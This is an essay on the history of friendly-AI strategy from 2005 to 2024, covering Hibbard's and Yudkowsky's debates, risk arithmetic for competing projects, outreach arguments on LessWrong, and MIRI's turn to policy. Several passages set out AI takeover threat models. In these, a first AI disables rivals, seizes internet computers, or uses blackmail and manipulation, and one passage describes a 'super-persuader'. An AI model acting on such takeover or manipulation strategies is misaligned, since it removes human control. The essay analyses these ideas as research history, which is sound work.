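Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, called the new theory an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good." He mainly objected that it discounted politics before superintelligence. He argued that even a fair procedure would have no effect unless somebody who believed in it built superintelligence first, and he found it hard to imagine a small nonprofit beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government.

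He also thought that if the institute got ahead, the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or publicized their work. He said this had happened to George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The precedent is mixed, because Hibbard also noted that the government later more or less gave up trying to suppress cryptography. But the government would only have to succeed once if the first superintelligence decides everything.

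Hibbard then asked what happens if the AI finds no coherent volition and shuts down. Yudkowsky meant this to be a safe failure, but other projects would continue, some with less careful methods. Hibbard thought the failure was likely, because a prediction of how humanity will develop is a range of possible futures, and people might want different things in each. Yudkowsky had allowed for this by having the AI leave such choices open. But an AI that leaves most choices open may not do much to stop a dangerous rival unless people at least agree that they want it stopped.

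The institute could not easily rely on politics either, since Hibbard still expected voters to reject a ban on other projects because they would want AI's benefits.

Part of Hibbard's critique is mistaken, because he accused Yudkowsky of planning a "final" state for humanity when Yudkowsky had described a starting point that could rewrite or abolish itself. Hibbard preferred a continuing interaction between people and the AI. In a 2004 design that he quoted on the mailing lists in June 2006, the AI keeps relearning how to recognize humans and their happiness, and the humans it currently recognizes confirm whether it is right. This gives living people a continuing say, but only about whether the AI recognizes them and their happiness correctly.

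On May 10, 2006, Hibbard put his political objection more bluntly in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an email to a Stanford mailing list. He asked whether the institute intended to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he wrote, "how will your design be enforced other than through government action?"

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) later generalized the point in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. A method that makes one AI safe does nothing about AIs elsewhere unless something spreads it, such as an international agreement, or the first AI built that way becomes the only global power. They also discussed having many AIs police one another. They warned that a plan to take over the world with the first AI would encourage governments to militarize AI. If they are right, the plan could bring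 back the motive to fight that Yudkowsky wanted to remove, because a general who does not trust the extrapolation would see only a foreign project about to seize control.

### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

On June 4, 2006, less than a month after Hibbard's question, Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in a message headed *Two draft papers* (2006). He called the chapter the new standard introduction to friendly AI, to replace his 2001 paper. Oxford University Press published it in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Its tenth section contains an answer to Hibbard, although Yudkowsky did not address it to him.

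Yudkowsky divided plans for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because one person or small group that refuses can make it fail catastrophically. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the states in the United Nations. A local strategy needs one group with enough determination, talent and money to complete a particular task.

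He considered unanimous strategies unworkable, though he noted that people propose them anyway. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work, but they take decades, depend partly on luck, and need more than one person to devote their whole life to them. He warned that history books make success look more likely than it is because they mostly cover the movements that had an effect. A local strategy is usually easier, since raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing world politics.

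Which kind of strategy can work depends on what AIs are able to do to people and to one another. Yudkowsky described four situations.

| Situation | What an unfriendly AI can do | What friendly AIs can do | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself. | A majority of friendly AIs can protect people from an unfriendly minority. | Most AIs must be friendly. |
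| Easy local | The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself. | Even one friendly AI, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones. | Somebody must build one friendly AI. |
| First-mover effect (hard local) | The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity. | If the first AI past the threshold is friendly, it can stop hostile AIs or otherwise secure humanity's future. | The first AI past the threshold must be friendly. |
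| Impossible unanimous | A single AI can wipe out humanity despite the friendly ones. | No AI can stop people from building one AI after another, or find another solution. | Every AI must be friendly, indefinitely. |

The majoritarian situation is close to the one that Hibbard's politics requires. Yudkowsky compared it to the world before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do only limited damage. Most researchers would not want to build an unfriendly AI, so they would copy designs that worked. He thought laws could help by making researchers publish their safety strategies or by penalizing those whose AIs cause damage. This view of legislation is much milder than his 2003 argument that Congress would make things worse.

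But he thought the first-mover effect was more likely, and gave three examples. In one, an AI that can improve itself becomes superintelligent within weeks, before any other project does. In another, one AI solves protein folding three days before its rival and invents nanotechnology six hours before the rival does, which is enough time to disable the rival's research. In the third, an AI takes over the internet's computers and keeps other AIs out, then uses its economic power, blackmail or skill at manipulating people to hold back competing projects.

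The protein folding example now looks less convincing. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program with no plans of its own, learned to predict the structure of most proteins with high accuracy. A university group had a similar program within a year. Solving the problem first was not enough to let anyone take over the world, but a first-mover effect is still possible because a more general AI could do more with the knowledge.

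In a September 2008 review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the blogger Bayesian Investor found Yudkowsky's claims about the speed of a takeover implausible, but thought his argument survived because it needs only an important first-mover advantage, which depends weakly on speed. This seems only partly right. A slow AI could keep its lead if rivals were equally slow, but if it took years to become dominant, competitors could copy it and governments could intervene, so its lead might be useful without being decisive.

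Yudkowsky's main reason for preparing for the first-mover effect was caution. A bridge built for trucks can also carry cars, but the reverse is not true. Similarly, he thought that an AI designed to stay friendly through a sudden jump in intelligence would probably also be safe if it improved slowly. If there were no sudden jump, he expected to be able to switch to making most AIs friendly. The comparison leaves out politics, where people who decide late that they need a movement may not have time to build one, since that takes decades, as he said himself.

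The first-mover effect also makes control of the winning project more important. By May 2012, the LessWrong forum post *Why a Human (Or Group of Humans) Might Create UnFriendly AI Halfway On Purpose* had objected that good intentions before gaining power are little assurance, because power changes how people behave. Its author expected a rich organization to get there first and steer the outcome to its own benefit while believing that it was helping humanity. One reader replied that builders could fix the AI's goals before they had the power, especially if other people were watching. Extrapolated volition would fix the goals in advance, but someone would still have to check that the builders had installed it.

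### Twenty projects

Yudkowsky concluded that a majoritarian strategy works only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. Suppose a campaign persuades 99% of AI developers to be careful. The campaign has succeeded if friendly AIs can contain the mistakes of the other 1%. But if one mistake could kill everyone, the campaign has only reduced the risk, and the least careful developer may determine the outcome.

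If 20 independent projects each had a 5% chance of making a fatal error, and no project could protect the world from another's error, the chance that none would fail would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare what persuasion and law could do.

| Illustrative case | Chance that no project makes a fatal error |
|---|---|
| 20 projects with a 5% risk each | 36% |
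| Persuasion cuts the risk to 1% each | 82% |
| Persuasion makes 19 projects perfectly safe, but one ignores it and has a 50% risk | 50% |
| Law leaves only 5 projects, with a 5% risk each | 77% |
| Law leaves 5 projects, but one is an outlaw with a 50% risk | 41% |

Persuasion can help a lot even when a single error is fatal, provided that it reaches everyone who could make that error. Making other projects more careful cannot make up for one reckless project. A law that cuts the number of projects also helps, unless it mostly removes the careful ones. Turchin and colleagues thought an international agency that could enforce such limits would amount to a world government designed to contain AI, and that only a spectacular accident might create enough support for it. They suggested chip factories as a practical place to start, since there were only about 200 in the world.

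If errors are survivable, the same 20 projects look much safer. On average, one will fail. If the world can survive two failures but not three, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 36% to 92%. If catastrophe happens only when at least half the projects fail, the chance of it is about one in 90 million. Under those conditions a majority is enough, and public persuasion could work much as it does for other dangerous products.

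The calculation assumes that the projects fail independently, which they might not. If all 20 use the same design, and that design has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that none fails is 95% instead of 36%. A common standard is therefore better than independent designs if any single failure is catastrophic. It is also slightly better if the world can survive two failures but not three, with a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe against 92%. But if catastrophe happens only when at least half the projects fail, a common standard is much worse, because it raises the probability of catastrophe from about one in 90 million to 5%. A legislature that wanted to impose one design, as Hibbard's draft law did, would need to know how many failures the world could survive.

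The projects may also disagree about whether an AI is safe to switch on, and then the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse." Armstrong (2012) proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that if the agents are identical, the best strategies available to them are also equilibria, meaning that no agent gains by departing from the strategy alone. Twenty projects that all wanted the same thing could therefore agree to be cautious without outside enforcement, but competing companies and countries would probably need it because their goals differ.

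Under the first-mover effect, only the first project past the threshold matters, because a friendly AI would protect everyone from the rest. If that project had a 5% risk of failure, the chance of success would be 95% however many other projects there were. But the project that finishes first may be the one that spent the least time on safety. Public support could still help by funding a careful project or slowing down careless ones.

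Yudkowsky wrote that whether a single AI can cause a catastrophe is a fact about the world that people can no more decide than the speed of light. This seems too strong, because although people can't decide how powerful an AI design could become, they can affect who gets enough computers to run it and how well other people can defend themselves. His easy local situation also depends partly on whether human institutions can reliably tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones, and people can improve those institutions.

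He did allow for some influence over the order in which technologies arrive. Later in the chapter, he classed speeding up a desirable technology as a local strategy and slowing down a dangerous one as a difficult majoritarian strategy. He wrote that stopping one altogether tends to require unanimity and is therefore impossible. He later called for a global halt to advanced AI.

### Possible before desirable

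In the chapter's discussion of making humans smarter, Yudkowsky also replied to people who would prefer to scan human brains into computers and improve them gradually before anyone built an AI. He advised asking whether this was possible before asking whether it was desirable, to "avoid getting emotionally attached to attractive options that are not actually options."

He thought it was very unlikely to happen in time, because anyone who understood the brain well enough to upgrade it would have more than enough knowledge and computing power to build an AI. He compared the plan to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747 instead of building a 747, which would be easier.

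The rule is useful in politics too. If voters love the idea of friendly AI before anyone can build it, they may oppose a slowdown they need. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2004, when he called arguing about what an AI should want "easy, fun, and distracting." He compared it to planning the victory party before the revolution, because what the builders want makes no difference until they know how to make an AI want it.

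But unlike wanting a bird the size of a 747, wanting friendly AI can affect whether anyone learns to build it. Some of the best evidence for this is in the same chapter, where Yudkowsky cited the "10-year rule," a finding that people in fields from mathematics to tennis need at least ten years of effort to do outstanding work. Researchers on friendly AI would therefore have to begin long before anyone urgently needed the results, and somebody would have to pay them during those years without knowing whether they would succeed. He also wrote that if no progress turned out to be possible yet, people should look for a way out of that situation as fast as they could.

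He also worried about the kind of AI the field was developing. He considered neural networks unsuitable for friendly AI because users cannot tell how the networks reach their decisions. In the worst case, he wrote, researchers would develop powerful methods that could produce an unfriendly AI, but would have to redo thirty years of work to produce a friendly one. Neural networks later became the basis of the most advanced AI. If the public had asked earlier for systems that people could understand, funders might have supported different research, though nobody can say whether that research would have worked.

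Public demand can also lead funders to support the wrong work. Yudkowsky expected that if the Gates Foundation offered ten million dollars for friendly AI research, thousands of scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to sound relevant without becoming interested in the problem. He wanted the field to have considerably more money than it did in 2006, but preferred long-term grants for talented young researchers to a giant project that might produce more noise than science.

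Researchers also need some idea of what people want before they can ask whether it is possible. An AI that predicts the considered wishes of all humanity may be impossible even if people could safely build one that cures diseases and leaves politics alone. If most people would be content with the more modest AI, researchers could concentrate on building it.

The right order therefore depends on the decision. A voter asked to fund ten years of research needs to know that success would be worth having and that the attempt is not hopeless. If she is later asked to let somebody switch the machine on, she needs evidence that it is safe, however much she wants it to be.

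## Persuading a few before persuading the public, 2009 to 2022

Between 2009 and 2022, most advocates of friendly AI tried to persuade researchers and donors rather than the general public. This habit grew out of a series of arguments, many of them on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and not out of a formal decision. The evidence on both sides was mostly anecdotes about trying to explain the problem to strangers.

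### Phone chargers and Skynet

In 2009 Michael Anissimov, a writer on future technology, used the release of the film *Terminator Salvation* to publicize a website of essays on friendly AI, which he named after Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the films. In the LessWrong post *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*, a forum member asked how such a site could change the minds of millions. The forum member had explained friendly AI to many clever people, and almost all of them found a reason to do nothing about it. The post's author suspected that most people copy the opinions around them, and gave the example of the many Britons who had started unplugging their phone chargers to save energy.

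The first reply used this example to question the value of a popular campaign for friendly AI. An unused charger draws very little power, so if environmental campaigns had mostly taught people to unplug chargers, such a campaign might achieve just as little. The commenter could not think of anything useful for an ordinary person to do except donate to the Singularity Institute.

The author answered that public opinion leads to serious research and policy planning, which lead to solutions. As evidence, the author cited a British government review of the economics of climate change, plans for new nuclear plants, and a hydroelectric project on the Severn estuary. But the government dropped the Severn project in 2010, and the first of the new nuclear plants is still unfinished. Solar power fits the theory better, because public subsidies created a market and the price of panels fell by around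 90% over the next decade. But engineers already knew how to make solar panels in 2009, whereas nobody knew how to make a friendly AI, so public money would have gone to research that might fail.

Some readers thought progress on the problem would persuade people better than publicity would. One suggested that Yudkowsky tell people about any interesting ideas he had had in the previous five years.

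The most detailed criticism came from a reader who had donated to the institute. This reader wrote that everybody already knew from decades of films that AI might kill us, and that they also knew about asteroids and engineered viruses. If the message was "don't build Skynet," funders would agree not to fund Skynet and researchers would say that they weren't building it. In the donor's view, the public had no reason to think the danger likely or close. The donor had read Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter several times and found a set of things that might happen, along with an analogy to nuclear chain reactions. Advocates, the donor argued, had to "link from possibility to likelihood," perhaps with a rough figure, such as a 1% chance of a hard takeoff within 20 years, and the reasoning behind it.

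Another reader replied that when human extinction is at stake, even a small probability is enough. Someone else pointed out that refusing to build AI until it is provably safe could also end in extinction, if people then faced some other threat without AI's help. Since both sides could appeal to extinction, they needed to compare the probabilities, as the donor had asked.

One commenter had tried the argument on two friends. One, a roommate, agreed that AI was a big deal but showed no sign of doing anything differently. The other was terrified, asked how anyone could go on living normally, and then decided to forget about it because he was so unlikely to make a difference. The commenter thought more people would donate if not donating brought as much disapproval as not recycling. That may be true, but creating that disapproval would take a mass movement.

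### Credibility and secrecy

A graduate student in mathematics argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that bad advocates do more harm than silence, because listeners who don't believe a speaker come to dislike the speaker's cause too, even if the claims are true. Most of the clever people the student knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. Yudkowsky had hurt his credibility by once explaining who would take responsibility for the planet's safety if a meteorite hit him, which implied that the responsibility was currently his.

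The student concluded that donations to the institute probably increased the risk of human extinction, and advised donors to withhold money until its staff took more care over what they said. Carl Shulman, who had written about friendly AI with Yudkowsky, thought that the institute had done the cause some harm but more good. Neither had measured the effect, and a student's acquaintances are a small and unusual sample. In 2014 the student added a note saying that the post had relied on an unrepresentative picture of the institute, and that the criticisms no longer applied. The general worry is still reasonable, because a clumsy campaign could make people less willing to listen to the next one.

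In 2011 another member argued for hiding the most alarming parts of the plan. *Self-improving AGI* covers two cases. If the public decides whether to build a self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), advocates have to inform and win over most of the world, which the author considered hopeless when about 40% of Americans were creationists. If developers would go ahead without consent, they only have to manage public opinion. The author thought outreach was harmless for the time being, because people who rejected the idea also thought it was impossible and wouldn't bother to fight it. The author said that in a decade or so, when robots had made the idea believable, developers should stop mentioning self-improvement and "just pretend it's roughly a human-level AI."

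The author wanted several countries to build the AI together, as at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The author also took CERN as a model for dealing with the public, which had accepted scientists' assurances that the laboratory's new collider would not destroy the world. But the physicists were not lying about what their machine could do. They could also point out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it, an argument that outsiders could check and that has no equivalent for superintelligence.

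One reader anticipated Dai's point that small, secretive teams would have fewer people looking for their mistakes. Secret teams also can't warn one another, so if one learns that a design seems friendly but isn't, the others may still build it. If the public caught the developers lying, it would stop believing them about anything. The reader added that the essay had already made its author a liability to any future project. The author accepted these drawbacks and added that a leak would cause an "absolutely fatal" public backlash. This comes close to conceding the argument, since a project run by many nations would have to keep thousands of people quiet for years. Hibbard had expected a similar backlash in 2003 and took it as a reason to ask for consent first.

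### A hundred thousand pamphlets

By 2013 the Singularity Institute had become MIRI and was concentrating on mathematics. In *MIRI strategy*, a LessWrong post from that year, a supporter asked why MIRI had no short, non-technical explanation of the danger for the public, and said that producing one should be its top priority. The supporter argued that an organization of MIRI's size would struggle to build the first AI, but might get a million people to worry about unfriendly AI. Even partial success in persuading the public would be useful, whereas a mathematical discovery might do harm by bringing AI closer. The supporter, who had been persuaded after about 20 minutes of conversation, suggested testing drafts on intelligent outsiders, such as management consultants, and revising them until the results stopped improving.

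Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, replied that direct appeals had mostly failed. A four-page pamphlet "accomplished nothing." The institute's early appeals attracted people interested in future technology, but apart from a few good ones, they reacted more or less randomly to basic arguments. Yudkowsky then wrote a long series of essays on clear thinking and a very long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In MIRI's experience, people who found it through these writings were much more likely to do something useful.

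Muehlhauser guessed that a charity that digs wells in Africa might have to distribute 1,000 pamphlets to get five useful responses, while MIRI might have to distribute 100,000. He did not report how many people had read the pamphlet that failed.

His guesses amount to a response rate of 0.5% for wells and 0.005% for AI. If a pamphlet costs ten cents to print and distribute, the wells charity pays $20 for each useful person and MIRI pays $2,000. Paying $2,000 would be cheap for a talented researcher but a waste of money for someone who donates $50 once. Muehlhauser thought MIRI could find useful people more cheaply by giving the Harry Potter story to leading universities and technology companies.

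This is the wrong measure for a political campaign. MIRI was looking for researchers and donors, so a reader who finished the pamphlet slightly worried but did nothing counted as a failure, whereas a politician would see that reader as a possible vote. The supporter also pointed out that one bad pamphlet is weak evidence against pamphlets in general. But nobody in the discussion ran the proposed test, and researchers did not compare persuasive texts about AI on large samples until years later.

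Several readers wanted to begin with influential people. One thought MIRI should court senior academics, because some junior researchers were working on friendly AI as a hobby during PhDs on other subjects and needed respected allies to do it openly without ruining their careers. A reader who worked on general AI asked for a technical argument before any pamphlet or video. The reader wrote that people in that field would be the ones to build an unfriendly AI, and that many of them were still unconvinced.

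Others feared what would happen if the public did listen. One commenter said that in President Obama's first term, regulators had made progress on mercury pollution, which few voters argued about, and much less on carbon dioxide, which had become a partisan issue. The contrast was less clear than that, since several states later challenged the mercury rule in the Supreme Court and won in 2015, though most power plants had complied by then. The same commenter worried that bright students would first hear about unfriendly AI from people who hate technology, and would dismiss it for that reason. Someone replied that public concern about the climate, however poorly informed, had encouraged companies to invest in clean energy. Another reader expected the public to overreact and then lose interest, and thought this would be far worse than obscurity.

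One commenter thought it would be harder to convince people that they could avoid unfriendly AI than to convince them that it was dangerous. In the commenter's view, it would not matter how much people knew unless they believed that they had "a realistic chance" of success. The commenter's example was Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. According to the commenter's summary of an interview with him, Schmidhuber thought that AI was close, saw no way to prevent a disaster, and continued his research. The friend who chose to forget about AI in 2009 had reacted similarly. Two examples don't prove much, but they are a problem for the pamphlet because MIRI could explain why AI was dangerous but had no design for a safe one to offer as grounds for hope.

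### "Just go do it"

On October 27, 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three people who doubted MIRI's strategy. Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Dario Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later co-founded Anthropic.

In Open Philanthropy's edited transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says that civilization was not dealing with friendly AI and that he did not expect it to start. MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it," by finding people who could solve the theoretical problems and raising enough money to pay them. He had never had much hope that MIRI could go to an AI project 30 years later, just before it destroyed the world, and hand over results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders would need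 to have worked with safety in mind from the beginning. He was looking for people to do research, and didn't much mind whether they could influence anyone else.

Karnofsky thought the problem was much too hard for a small team that Yudkowsky had trained. He wanted friendly AI to become an academic field like string theory, with many brilliant people working on it independently. Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic if he could imagine how everyone could learn to build a friendly AI without somebody having built an unfriendly one five years earlier. He expected only about 10% of the work to concern the AI's goals and the other 90% to be building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard. If MIRI published that 90%, careless developers could use it too.

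Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often with governments taking control of it. MIRI's summary of the conversation (2014) listed this as one of the main disagreements. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety and do something useful, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

They disagreed most sharply about politicians. Yudkowsky ranked threats from easiest to hardest for a government to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology, and friendly AI. He thought governments stopped understanding somewhere between viruses and nanotechnology. He could imagine politicians putting $100 million into AI if prominent researchers told them they needed it against terrorists, but he doubted that anyone could explain friendly AI to them. Karnofsky strongly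 disagreed. Amodei said officials understood more than Yudkowsky supposed, and that the US military's research agency had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about persuading people that AI is dangerous, since members of Congress now write bills about superintelligence. His doubts about arguing for friendly AI have held up better, because a senator can see the risk in a machine that nobody controls without any idea of what would make one safe.

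Over the next few years, the strategy of persuading a few influential people worked, but with consequences few of its supporters had planned for. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gave $10 million to safety research in 2015, and helped found OpenAI that December. His co-founder Sam Altman had written earlier that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Both men accepted the argument that AI was dangerous and responded by building it. A campaign aimed at voters might have led to regulation instead, or to nothing. MIRI worked mainly on research until it moved toward policy, as it explained in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

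### What other parties could agree to

While MIRI worked on the mathematics, a few researchers began to ask what governments would have to agree on. In economics, a "public good" is something, such as national defense, that benefits everyone but that private companies are likely to undersupply. When the good is global, there is no world government to make up the shortfall. Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, used a classification by the economist Scott Barrett to identify the parts of friendly AI that countries would fail to provide.

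Barrett sorts global public goods by whose effort matters. Asteroid defense depends on the single best effort, because one capable country can deflect an asteroid for the whole world. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest effort, because one country can let it survive. Limiting climate change depends on everyone's combined efforts. Other goods require countries to refrain from something, such as using nuclear weapons, or to agree on a common standard, such as a way of measuring time.

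Wulfsohn compared the technical problem to asteroid defense. A country building superintelligence has its own reasons to control it, so it would probably try seriously to solve the problem if it were not racing anyone. He was more worried about what the winner would do with the benefits. A government could give the AI values that favor its own citizens or political allies, and everyone else would have to rely on the government's restraint. Other countries would expect the worst and rush to finish first, leaving less time for safety.

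He modeled his solution on the taboo against using nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since 1945, even when a nuclear power was fighting a country that had none. He attributed this partly to a shared understanding of how terrible nuclear war would be, and thought that if the countries able to build superintelligence understood it equally well, a similar taboo might develop, perhaps with the help of a treaty. Persuading people, mainly governments, would then be part of the solution.

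A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, however, while a government that had slightly biased its AI could deny having done so. If one careless project can cause a catastrophe despite a friendly AI elsewhere, the technical problem is more like disease eradication than asteroid defense. Wulfsohn assumed throughout that governments would lead the development of superintelligence, although he recognized that companies were leading it in 2016, as they still are.

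In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) looked for policies that people with very different values could support. For economic equality, for example, they looked for a simple rule that turns the weight a person gives it today into the weight the same person should give it in the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. They did not try to settle how much anyone should care about equality today. If the rule increases every weight, a socialist and a libertarian will still disagree, but both should care more about equality in those circumstances than they do now.

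A guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would cost about $304 trillion a year, nearly four times the world's 2017 output of $81 trillion. If output rose 75-fold, to about $6 quadrillion, the same income would take only 5% of it. Bostrom and colleagues thought superintelligence could make that growth, a little over six doublings, possible. Someone who opposes a guaranteed income today because of its cost might then support it. Bostrom and colleagues called this kind of cheap generosity "epsilon-magnanimity," after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

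They ended up with a dozen aims.

| Area | What policy should aim for | Why different parties might agree |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Safe superintelligence, soon enough for people alive today to benefit; good safety methods; drastic action if a failure to cooperate would otherwise be catastrophic; as little chaos as possible | Almost everyone loses if AI destroys the world or the benefits never arrive. |
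| Allocation | A share of the benefits for everyone; a small part of the new wealth for causes that people oppose only because of cost; no needless upheaval in who has wealth and power | Everyone bears the risk, and nobody knows who will come out ahead. |
| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer; limits on how fast new minds multiply | Developers could copy digital minds cheaply, in numbers that outvote or impoverish everybody else. |
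| Process | Wise and technically competent decision-makers; fast decisions, or slower AI; rules that can change | Existing institutions may be too slow, and some of their assumptions may no longer hold. |

Giving everyone a share of the benefits is probably the easiest of these proposals to defend in public. Bostrom and colleagues imagined a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk, so fairness gives her a claim on the gains. Drastic action would be harder to defend, since it might mean worldwide surveillance or a single global authority. Bostrom and colleagues did not poll any of the parties whose agreement they predicted.

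Consent is not one of the dozen aims, although Bostrom and colleagues called it a hugely important principle. They worried that a "super-persuader," an AI able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, would make people's agreement meaningless. They also considered that voting might come to seem pointless if an AI could predict what people want. Both concerns are about what happens once such an AI exists, so they aren't reasons to avoid asking people before anyone builds it.

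### What Americans said in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling company YouGov conducted in June 2018. After reading a short definition of AI, 41% supported developing it and 22% opposed it.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked about "high-level machine intelligence," which they defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. Support fell to 31%, with 27% opposed. When asked about the effects of such machines, 26% of respondents expected them to be good on balance and 34% expected them to be bad, including 12% of all respondents who chose the worst answer, an extremely bad outcome that might include human extinction. Separately, 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management, though few people would probably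 disagree with that statement.

About one American in eight chose the extinction answer before any large campaign had urged them to, which supports the donor's 2009 claim that people already knew AI might kill them. The survey is less informative about friendly AI. Its definition described machines that are good at jobs, which is well short of superintelligence, and omitted whether they would reliably act for people's good. Some of the 27% might have welcomed an AI they could trust, and mentioning machines that nobody could control might have changed the minds of some of the 31%.

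### Grace on slowing AI

On December 22, 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Katja Grace published an essay called *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace led AI Impacts, the research group that had published Wulfsohn's article. She observed that people who feared an AI would seize the world and destroy humanity had often planned to build another AI that would seize the world first and not destroy humanity. She thought trying to stop anyone from building the dangerous AI was a more ordinary idea, but her colleagues tended to dismiss it without much thought.

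Some of them believed that nobody can stop a valuable technology. Grace listed many that people had slowed or stopped, including human cloning, nuclear power, geoengineering and much medical research, though she thought some of this restraint was a mistake. Her examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it would work for AI. Few of these technologies promised as much money or military power as AI, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

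Others thought AI was an arms race, so slowing down would just let someone worse win. Grace replied that this depends on the payoffs, because winning is worthless if the winner's AI kills everyone. Suppose, for example, that a company is sure to win if it races, and that its AI would then have a 40% chance of killing everyone. If it slows down and its rival doesn't, the rival wins, and the risk is 50%. If both slow down, the risk falls to 10%. Racing gives humanity a 60% chance of survival. If *p* is the probability that the rival also slows down, slowing down gives a chance of 0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is higher than 60% when *p* is above 25%. A company that also cares about who ends up in charge would need a higher *p* to prefer slowing down.

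Grace also thought persuasion might be easier than her colleagues assumed and might not have to reach everybody. Researchers could decline to work on the most dangerous systems, funders could put their money elsewhere, and chip manufacturers could choose their customers. AI Impacts had surveyed machine learning researchers that summer, and 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

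She argued that even clumsy rules can slow a technology down, in answer to the old complaint that politicians would never understand AI well enough to regulate it.

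## Taking the danger to the public without a solution, 2023 to 2025

Less than six months after Grace's essay, three public appeals in the spring of 2023 had made the danger of AI front-page news. None of them included a design for a safe superintelligence, which MIRI had spent two decades looking for. After seeing the response, MIRI changed its mind about the public, and by 2024 it was mainly trying to persuade governments to stop AI development.

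### Three appeals in ten weeks

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies refused, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. The signatories wanted experts to use the time to write safety rules that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt," and looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had.

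Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, so he didn't sign it. He thought a six-month pause was too short for a problem that could easily take thirty years to solve. A week later he published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* in TIME magazine. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, track all sales of such chips, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. The limit would fall as training methods improved, and would apply to militaries too. He wrote that countries should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should be willing to bomb a rogue data center.

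On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war." The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of scientists. The statement proposed no policy, so people who wanted to ban superintelligence could sign it alongside people who were building it.

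In 2013 Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone could explain friendly AI to politicians. In 2023 MIRI found that his article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and that people with no technical background mostly reacted sensibly. That autumn Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their "p(doom)," their estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. One guest was Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive. His *Written statement* (2023) for the forum still introduced MIRI as an institute that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Within weeks he announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

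### The argument for stopping

MIRI lost hope in research before it found any in politics. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran it, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed," and it spent the next two years looking for another plan. The reasoning in Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* and the communications strategy that followed it goes roughly like this:

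1. Companies may well build AI smarter than people within a few years. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median forecast for human-level AI was nine years.
2. Nobody will know how to align it by then.
3. A misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it.
4. Governments could prevent this with an international agreement, and the events of 2023 suggest that they might.
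5. They will agree to something strong enough only if officials understand the danger, and elected officials pay attention to voters.
6. MIRI should therefore try to persuade officials and the public to stop AI development.

MIRI did not expect this to work. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. A critic therefore can't easily refute the argument by pointing out how difficult a treaty would be, and has to show that another plan has a better chance.

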